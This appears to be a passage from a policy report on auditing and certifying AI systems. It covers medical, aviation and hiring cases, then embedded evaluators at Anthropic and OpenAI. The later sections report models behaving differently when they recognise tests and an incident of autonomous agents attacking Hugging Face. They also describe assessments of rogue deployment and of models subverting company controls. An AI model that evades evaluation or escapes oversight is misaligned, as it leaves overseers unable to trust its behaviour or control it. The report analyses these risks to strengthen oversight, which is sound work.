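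The fallback costs money because the bank must employ people who can decide without the network. Their stated reasons may also be rationalisations, but Anna can check written reasons against the bank's lending policy and appeal the decision, as Maclure's argument suggests. The bank should also report how often it uses the fallback. If a fifth of refusals need it, the network is a poor choice for this job, and there is a strong case for Rudin's remedy of a readable model.

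The draft does not show how the network combines its inputs, so it would not satisfy an engineer looking for a fault or an assessor looking for discrimination. They would need their own version, with tests across thousands of files. An insulin pump would need another version. Patients need to know whether to trust the next dose, so the pump should warn them when its glucose readings fall outside the range in which it was tested. The faithfulness test would check those warnings against recorded failures, and the usefulness test would measure whether patients respond correctly within a minute or two. As a fallback, the pump could return to a dose the doctor had set in advance.

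## What happened when AI systems were audited or certified in practice?

The test for Anna's refusal letter has not been used in practice, but developers, regulators and hired auditors have already assessed many real AI systems, with uneven results. Assessors who could run a system on suitable data found faults that were not apparent from its documents. New York City left employers to decide whether its audit law covered their hiring tools, and few have published an audit.

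### A film that reads its viewers' faces

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried to certify RIOT themselves. RIOT is an art installation showing a film that changes with the viewer's expression, which a neural network classifies from webcam footage as angry, afraid, calm or surprised. Nobody maintained the original software any more, so they rebuilt it and assessed their own version. They used a catalogue of questions on six aspects of trustworthiness from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, but had time to answer only the parts on reliability and fairness.

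The rebuilt network classified 54 per cent of faces correctly, against 25 per cent for guessing. Running it showed that its confidence in its answers was only about 27 per cent, a problem the accuracy figures had hidden. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread its confidence over the four emotions, was 1.38, almost the same as the 1.39 (ln 4) of a network that gave every emotion 25 per cent. The training images were also mostly of white people, and few showed the very young or the old.

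The researchers then built a larger network, with more than 300,000 weights instead of about 1,700. They added photographs and labelled every face by sex, race and age group. Accuracy rose to 68 per cent, above the 60 per cent minimum, and confidence rose to 79 per cent. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

An independent assessor might have disagreed. A network that is 79 per cent confident but right only 68 per cent of the time is overconfident, so the rise in confidence is not clearly an improvement. The researchers had also changed the test photographs, which makes the two accuracy figures hard to compare. The new network was right only 46 per cent of the time for people aged 70 or over. The researchers couldn't find more photographs of old people, and reasoned that this group was not the installation's main audience. That may be acceptable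 for an art show, but a certificate should then exclude older viewers from its scope instead of calling the system fair.

Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that other uses would require a fix and that passing does not amount to compliance with the AI Act. The exercise was most useful for finding faults during development, when the people who found them could also correct them.

### Neural networks in the cockpit

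EASA, the European aviation regulator, ran two projects with the Swiss company Daedalean between July 2019 and May 2021. The first was on a neural network that guides landings from camera images, and the second was on one that spots other aircraft. The partners wanted to know whether a development process adapted from conventional avionics could cover every step, from collecting data to running the network on board. By the end of the second project, Cima and colleagues had examined each step and listed what still needed research.

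They also corrected the first project's account of testing, which had given the impression that developers could use the test data while still choosing between networks. Doing so can invalidate the performance guarantee. The same problem arises when a provider can retake a secret test until it passes. The report's disclaimer rules out any expectation of future certification. The projects showed how a company could build up evidence, but they did not show that Daedalean's networks were safe enough to fly.

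The American regulator, the FAA, started from a product instead. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, proposed a small neural network that suggests the best cruising altitude to the pilot and needs much less computing than the algorithm it would replace. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA then approved an "issue paper", which records how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude from this that existing processes can certify machine learning.

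The demonstration is weaker than it sounds, because an issue paper settles how a company may show compliance but does not itself approve the equipment. Collins also chose the function for its low risk. The pilot can ignore its advice, and it belongs to level D, the lowest level for which the aircraft software standard, DO-178C, sets any objectives. Level D requires neither structural coverage nor a code review, so the FAA did not have to find a substitute for two of the kinds of evidence that are unavailable for a neural network.

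The first edition of ED-324, the joint standard that both regulators are helping to write, will not fill that gap. It is scheduled for mid-2026 and covers only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for the two higher levels. EASA worried that even this edition would arrive too late to support the aviation rules the agency is preparing in response to the AI Act. Meanwhile, EASA has been handling several manufacturers' applications case by case. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year.

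### Medical devices in the United States

Medicine has a much longer record of assessing AI systems. By early 2026, the FDA's public list included more than 1,300 AI devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology. The FDA reviews the manufacturer's evidence, usually to decide whether a device is as safe and effective as one already on sale, and can refuse to authorize the device.

The evidence behind an authorisation can be very good. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that developed it, and his colleagues had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Before the trial, they set targets of finding more than 85 per cent of patients with the disease and clearing more than 82.5 per cent of those without it. The system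 found 87 per cent and cleared 91 per cent. The trial could not show whether fewer people would lose their sight, because that depends on whether the patients it identifies get treatment.

Few devices have evidence like this. Eric Wu and colleagues, in *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), read the FDA's public summaries for 130 devices approved between 2015 and 2020. Manufacturers had tested 126 of them only on past records, and 93 of the summaries did not report a test at more than one site. Testing at several sites matters because a network can do well at one hospital and worse at another, as the pneumonia network did. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) looked for published clinical validation of 521 devices and found none for 226, and randomised trials for only 22.

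Both studies relied on public documents, so the FDA may have seen better evidence than those documents contain. But a hospital choosing between two products can't see that evidence.

Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 authorised AI devices a total of 182 times. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices without reported clinical validation tended to have more recalls.

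Manufacturers recall a device only after somebody notices a fault, so the 6 per cent recall rate is not a failure rate. Popular devices have more users who might notice a fault. However, the early recalls suggest that some faults could have been found before approval.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must examine the tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that it uses the tool. For each sex and racial group, the auditor divides the group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio, although American regulators use 0.8. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with the law, though applicants could still sue under discrimination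 law.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the study. Only 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice to applicants. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets one of these conditions.

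Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and, by November 2024, had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The reports came from about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications. The researchers could not find a 2024 successor for about half of the 2023 reports.

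In 53 per cent of the published audits, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8. But the law lets auditors pool past data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, so its results were not evidence about the tool.

Missing data was a bigger problem, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, and another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all 200 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 37.5 per cent (450 of 1,200) and the ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under this extreme assumption,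 and 28 per cent could if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

The law also requires auditors to assess scoring tools by the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5 per cent of scorers could therefore report a ratio near 1 for two groups even if it interviews them at very different rates.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. An employer that ignored the law for a year could owe about half a million dollars. But Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the time they published.

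In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law ineffective. The city department responsible for enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. They also tested the city's complaint line and found that 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

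Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had access to the city's technology office but seldom asked for its help. The department mainly waited for complaints and received very few. Few would be expected even with a working telephone line, since rejected applicants rarely know that a tool ranked them badly.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells the audits the law requires. The department declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Those were arguably the most important recommendations,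 because the others mostly improve how it handles cases that somebody else has found.

Enforcement may get stricter. The department has a new commissioner, more staff and a research and analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. Connecticut's law draws on New York's but does not require an audit. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell people about the tool and the data it uses, and courts may consider voluntary bias testing.

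### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, IMDA, began a voluntary scheme to match organisations that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be in use or about to be, and the tester had to come from outside the organisation. Testers examined the whole application, not just the language model inside it, and did not audit procedures.

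Seventeen organisations and 16 testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places, took part in an initiative by IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation to test AI applications. The tests had no common pass mark, because an error rate that is tolerable in a staff helpdesk might be dangerous in a clinic. The testers found that suitable test data rarely existed and that they often had to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answers. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that they also needed human experts throughout, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. For now, this need for experts limits how far anyone can automate such tests.

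The pilot could not show how reliable generative AI applications are in general, because participants volunteered and a company with a poor product had little reason to join. It also could not show what happens when a tester wants to fail a product, because nobody had the power to block one. The foundation mainly hoped to inform future standards and perhaps an accreditation scheme. IMDA then drafted a voluntary testing guide that covers four risks: false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and deliberate attacks.

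### What did it cost?

Few of the organisations involved have published their costs. The official figures are mostly estimates or fees, and leave out much of the work.

| Item | Time or cost | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the AI Act's requirements for a system worth €170,000 | €6,000–7,000 | European Commission estimate, 2021 |
| Verifying that system | €3,000–7,500 | European Commission estimate, 2021 |
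| Setting up a quality management system | €193,000–330,000, then about €71,000 a year | Study for the Commission, 2021 |
| FDA review of a device similar to an existing one | $24,335 | Official standard fee, fiscal year 2025 |
| EASA's projects with Daedalean | About 10 and 11 months | The partners |
| Singapore's pilot | Less than four months, "hundreds of hours" | The organiser |

The Commission's cost figures are forecasts that predate the final Act and its standards. By these estimates, a company without a quality management system could spend far more on setting one up than on checking any one product. The FDA's fee covers only its review, and a trial with 900 patients costs many times more.

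The figure for Singapore comes from an event page, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. If it covers all the testing, the average was under 60 hours per application, which is enough to find obvious faults but not to demonstrate a very low failure rate. In New York, employers and software vendors negotiate prices privately with the auditors, and the law doesn't require anyone to disclose the prices. The law also created work for outsiders. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours just finding, archiving and extracting data from audits that the city could have collected in one place.

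### Which assessments were useful?

| Case | Who chose the assessor? | Was there a pass mark? | Could anyone block the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | The developers assessed themselves | Yes, for accuracy | No |
| Collins's altitude advice | The law assigns it to the FAA | Agreed with the FAA | Yes |
| IDx-DR | The law assigns it to the FDA | Yes, before the trial | Yes |
| New York hiring tools | The employer or vendor | No | Not for a poor ratio |
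| Singapore's pilot | The organiser matched them | No common one | No |

The clearest results came from systems with one narrow job and measurable errors. Specialists can establish whether a patient has diabetic eye disease, and Collins could presumably compare its network's altitudes with correct ones from the conventional algorithm. A hiring tool has no such reference, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. New York avoided that difficulty by asking only for selection rates, which are easy to calculate but don't measure whether the tool picks the right people.

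Access to the system also helped. Autischer and colleagues discovered the low confidence only by running the network, and Singapore's testers needed to see the steps inside an application. New York's auditors could often work from a table of past scores, which is enough to compare groups but not to find out why their scores differ.

The power to refuse a product mattered less for finding faults than for acting on them. The emotion-recognition researchers and the Singapore testers learned useful things although nobody could stop a product, but they were working with people who wanted to know. The FDA could refuse devices, yet it authorised many with little public evidence. The power to refuse therefore seems to help most when the regulator has also decided what evidence to demand, as the FDA had for IDx-DR.

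The audit rules were different in New York, where compliance was empty. Employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them, no audit result could count as a failure, nobody had to send the audit to the city, and enforcement depended on complaints from people who couldn't see the harm. ISO/IEC 42001 certification has a related weakness, since a company can pass without anyone testing its product.

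Five hand-picked cases can't prove that any of these features caused the results. Aviation and medicine had strong regulators and a habit of reporting faults long before AI, and Collins deliberately chose an easy function. Hiring might have gone badly under any law because fairness is hard to measure. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors is better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned factories to the old and new arrangements. New York could run a similar experiment by inspecting a random half of large employers and comparing how many in each half publish a proper audit the following year.

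## Can general-purpose AI models be assured in the same way?

Assessors have done best with systems that have one narrow job, such as finding diabetic eye disease. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do thousands of jobs, most of which its maker doesn't know in advance, so an ordinary conformity assessment has no defined job to start from. European law gives the makers of these models duties but doesn't require a certificate. Two leading American developers have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Some of these evaluators can see and publish more than a notified body would, but they can't stop a release.

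### Certification without an intended use

A notified body that assesses an insulin pump starts from the pump's intended purpose, which is to dose insulin for certain patients using a certain sensor. From that purpose, the body can work out which glucose readings to test, what could go wrong and who is responsible.

No developer can describe in advance all the situations in which a language model will be used. One user wants a poem, another wants advice about chest pain, and a company's program sends in 10,000 CVs. Under the rule of three, if a system passes n random tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This holds only if the tests have the same mix of situations as actual use, and that mix changes whenever a hospital or a bank connects the model to its own software. Some users also search for inputs that make the model misbehave. A failure that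 occurs once in 10 million randomly chosen requests can happen every day if people share the wording that triggers it.

Nobody can list every hazard of a general-purpose model either. In 2026, autonomous AI systems belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the incident arose during development, long before there was a final version, which is what outsiders usually test. An assessment just before sale would have come too late to prevent it.

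Responsibility is also split. Suppose a company builds a CV-ranking tool on another company's language model, and the tool marks down women. The tool's provider must do the conformity assessment, but only the model's maker knows the training data and can change the weights. The problem is worse if an employer pastes CVs into a chatbot and asks for a ranking. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The employer might then have to do an assessment it has no means of carrying out.

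Even a sound certificate for the model would give little information about products built on it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, warned about the "harness", the software that turns a model into an agent. A better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the model may miss what the agent can do.

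One response is to assess the company instead of the product. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It examined whether the participating companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment" (operating without anyone's knowledge or agreement), whether they might try, and whether safeguards would stop them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, not tied to each release. This kind of assessment doesn't require a defined intended use, because it examines one hazard in one known place. It doesn't cover what customers do with the model.

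### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because engineers deliberately wrote software that detected the test and ran the engine differently. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial, with tidy dilemmas and made-up company names.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the researchers' human baseline. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the model's score probably understates the present problem.

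A model's ability to recognise tests makes the results less reliable only if it behaves differently when it does so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier joint work with OpenAI which found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects models' behaviour. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, which would normally show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If it recognised 80 per cent of them and behaved well for that reason, only the other 600 count, and they show only that the rate is below 1 in 200. If it recognised all of them, the tests show nothing about its behaviour in use. An assessor can't simply correct for this, because nobody knows the true recognition rate.

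Investigators caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is records of its behavior during training and everyday use, when fewer cues indicated a test. Outsiders can't get those records unless the company shares them or the law requires it to.

### What European law requires

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews,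 *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards exist, but it gives no presumption of conformity. Under the safety chapter, a provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in a written framework, tests the model against them and sends the Commission a report. It should also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider can't find anyone qualified.

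Much of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI resembles a process standard. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the code's eighth commitment, which requires a provider to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that all this works. Those people must have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. An outsider could check that a provider has filled these roles, but would find it much harder to check whether the people in them judged a new model's risks correctly.

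The Commission has stronger powers than a notified body. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, require a provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines on the same scale as those for high-risk systems. But it uses these powers after a model reaches the market, and a provider doesn't need its approval to release one.

Its new role in pre-market assessment is limited to choosing the notified body for some high-risk systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. A face-recognition product might qualify, but a general chatbot built on the same model would not, because the intended purpose still decides which rules apply. In the recitals of the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council confirm that an AI system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and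 safety.

The same amendment shows how a law could work without relying on a system's intended purpose. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this, as well as general image generators if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them.

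An assessor could turn that into a test by trying several thousand known tricks and counting how many succeed. The result wouldn't establish a maximum failure rate in use, since people keep inventing new tricks, but it would expose a provider with weak safeguards. This approach works because legislators named one hazard. They could name others, such as help with making biological weapons, but only those somebody has already thought of.

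### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR's staff what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this as a way to be accountable for decisions based on information the company can't publish. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

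Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls within them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

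These terms are better than the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication or cut any passage, but did neither.

The first big test of closer access came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, not just the categories it had announced in October. Anthropic said the redacted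 details could help other developers move faster.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Members of Parliament therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as a lift passenger trusts a notified body's. However, nobody has a duty to check METR the way an accreditor checks a notified body.

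METR's closer access produced a useful disagreement with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who saw only the public documents would have had little basis for raising that possibility.

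The assessment was also small. METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its view of the July models in November, nearly four months later. At twice its earlier pace, Anthropic would by then have made progress that previously took more than seven months.

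### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined task. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

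Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to assess whether training encourages models to subvert the company's controls, whether tough tests can provoke this, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The question about internal use is the closest to testing a car's emissions on the road, because it concerns what models do outside tests.

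Transluce's terms are the most fully public. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that of an employee.

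Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees with concerns may well stay silent under that rule. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal.

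OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. As a start, Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

### Compared with a notified body

| | Notified body under the AI Act | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Documents and data; weights only as a last resort | Internal tools, much like the company's own risk assessors | A few models and selected evaluations |
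| Publication | Issues a certificate and informs authorities of refusals | Publishes its own report, with no veto | Publishes its own report, except on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Must keep the provider's information confidential | Anthropic decides what to redact | OpenAI can request redactions |
| Payment | The provider pays | None for the November report, apart from free use of the models | None, apart from computing costs |
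| Power to stop a release | Can refuse or withdraw the certificate | None | None |

The evaluators are more open than notified bodies. A notified body tells the public little about why it approved a product, while METR can explain its reasoning and object to a redaction. An evaluator that refuses payment doesn't have to fear losing fees, but it still depends on the company for the access it needs to do its work.

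Independence also depends partly on personal ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges suggests that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to decline the work. That may be right, but the few people who understand these models well enough to assess them tend to know one another, so a strict rule applied today might leave no qualified evaluators. Goodfire's difficulty is more commercial. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than 5 billion dollars, and thinks its assignment looks much like contract work.

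Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have authority that METR lacks. They work for a regulator that can give orders, and the bank can't remove them. METR wrote in an earlier statement that it had not intended to claim "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight. It has gained much more access since then, but no additional authority.

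### Grading the audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which would help readers tell a six-week pilot from a deep investigation. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all developers of frontier models, and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

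The levels grade confidence in the audit's findings, not the safety of the model, so a company could get a terrible result from an excellent audit. This separation is sensible because it is easier to agree on the quality of evidence than on an acceptable level of risk. An auditor can record whether it saw the training data, chose its own tests and interviewed staff in private. Companies may, however, advertise a high level as if it were a safety rating, much as some already do with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The levels have no legal force of their own.

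### Licensing private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market in regulation in 2023. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these bodies. The bodies could hire specialists at market salaries and update their methods faster than a legislature can, and the government would only need to check their results.

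The plan depends on whether the government can measure those results. It can count road deaths, but for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, it would have to judge the verifiers by their methods, which requires the expertise it hoped to get from them. Verifiers would also compete for customers, so they would have the same reason to be lenient as a notified body, or a stronger one if companies can easily switch verifiers.

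California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had the state designate such bodies. Developers that chose to be certified would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. That protection would have raised the same problem as presuming that a certified lending system's decisions are correct, since an injured person can rarely show what went wrong inside a model. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in May of that year. California instead enacted SB 53, which doesn't require an audit but does require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

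According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready by 15 December 2026 on how governments could fund embedded evaluators and protect their access and independence.

### Certify early or wait?

The case against certifying these models now is strong. Certifiers would check what they can, mostly procedures and known hazards, but customers would assume the certificate covers everything else too. A hospital might take it to mean that the model is safe for patients. Models that behave better when they detect a test would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Once a weak test has legal force, companies will train their models to pass it and will oppose replacing it.

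But waiting to give an outsider authority leaves each company to choose its own threshold, test its own model and decide whether the result is acceptable, usually while racing competitors to release it. METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold show that informed people can read the same evidence differently. Good test methods are also unlikely to emerge in the meantime, because evaluators learn what to look for by doing assessments.

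A law could require the inspection without guaranteeing a certificate. It would give evaluators access that a company can't withdraw, and let them publish their conclusions and describe what they had to leave out. The unredacted report should go to a public authority. The EU's Court of Justice adopted a similar solution for credit agencies' secrets, and it would be a better answer to Anthropic's worry about helping competitors than withholding the full report from everyone. Assessors could later certify narrow claims that they can check, such as that a company's monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

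Part of this needs no new legislation in Europe, because the Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. If it appointed people with METR's or Apollo Research's experience, they would report to an authority that can restrict the model, and the developer could not end the assessment by withdrawing their access.
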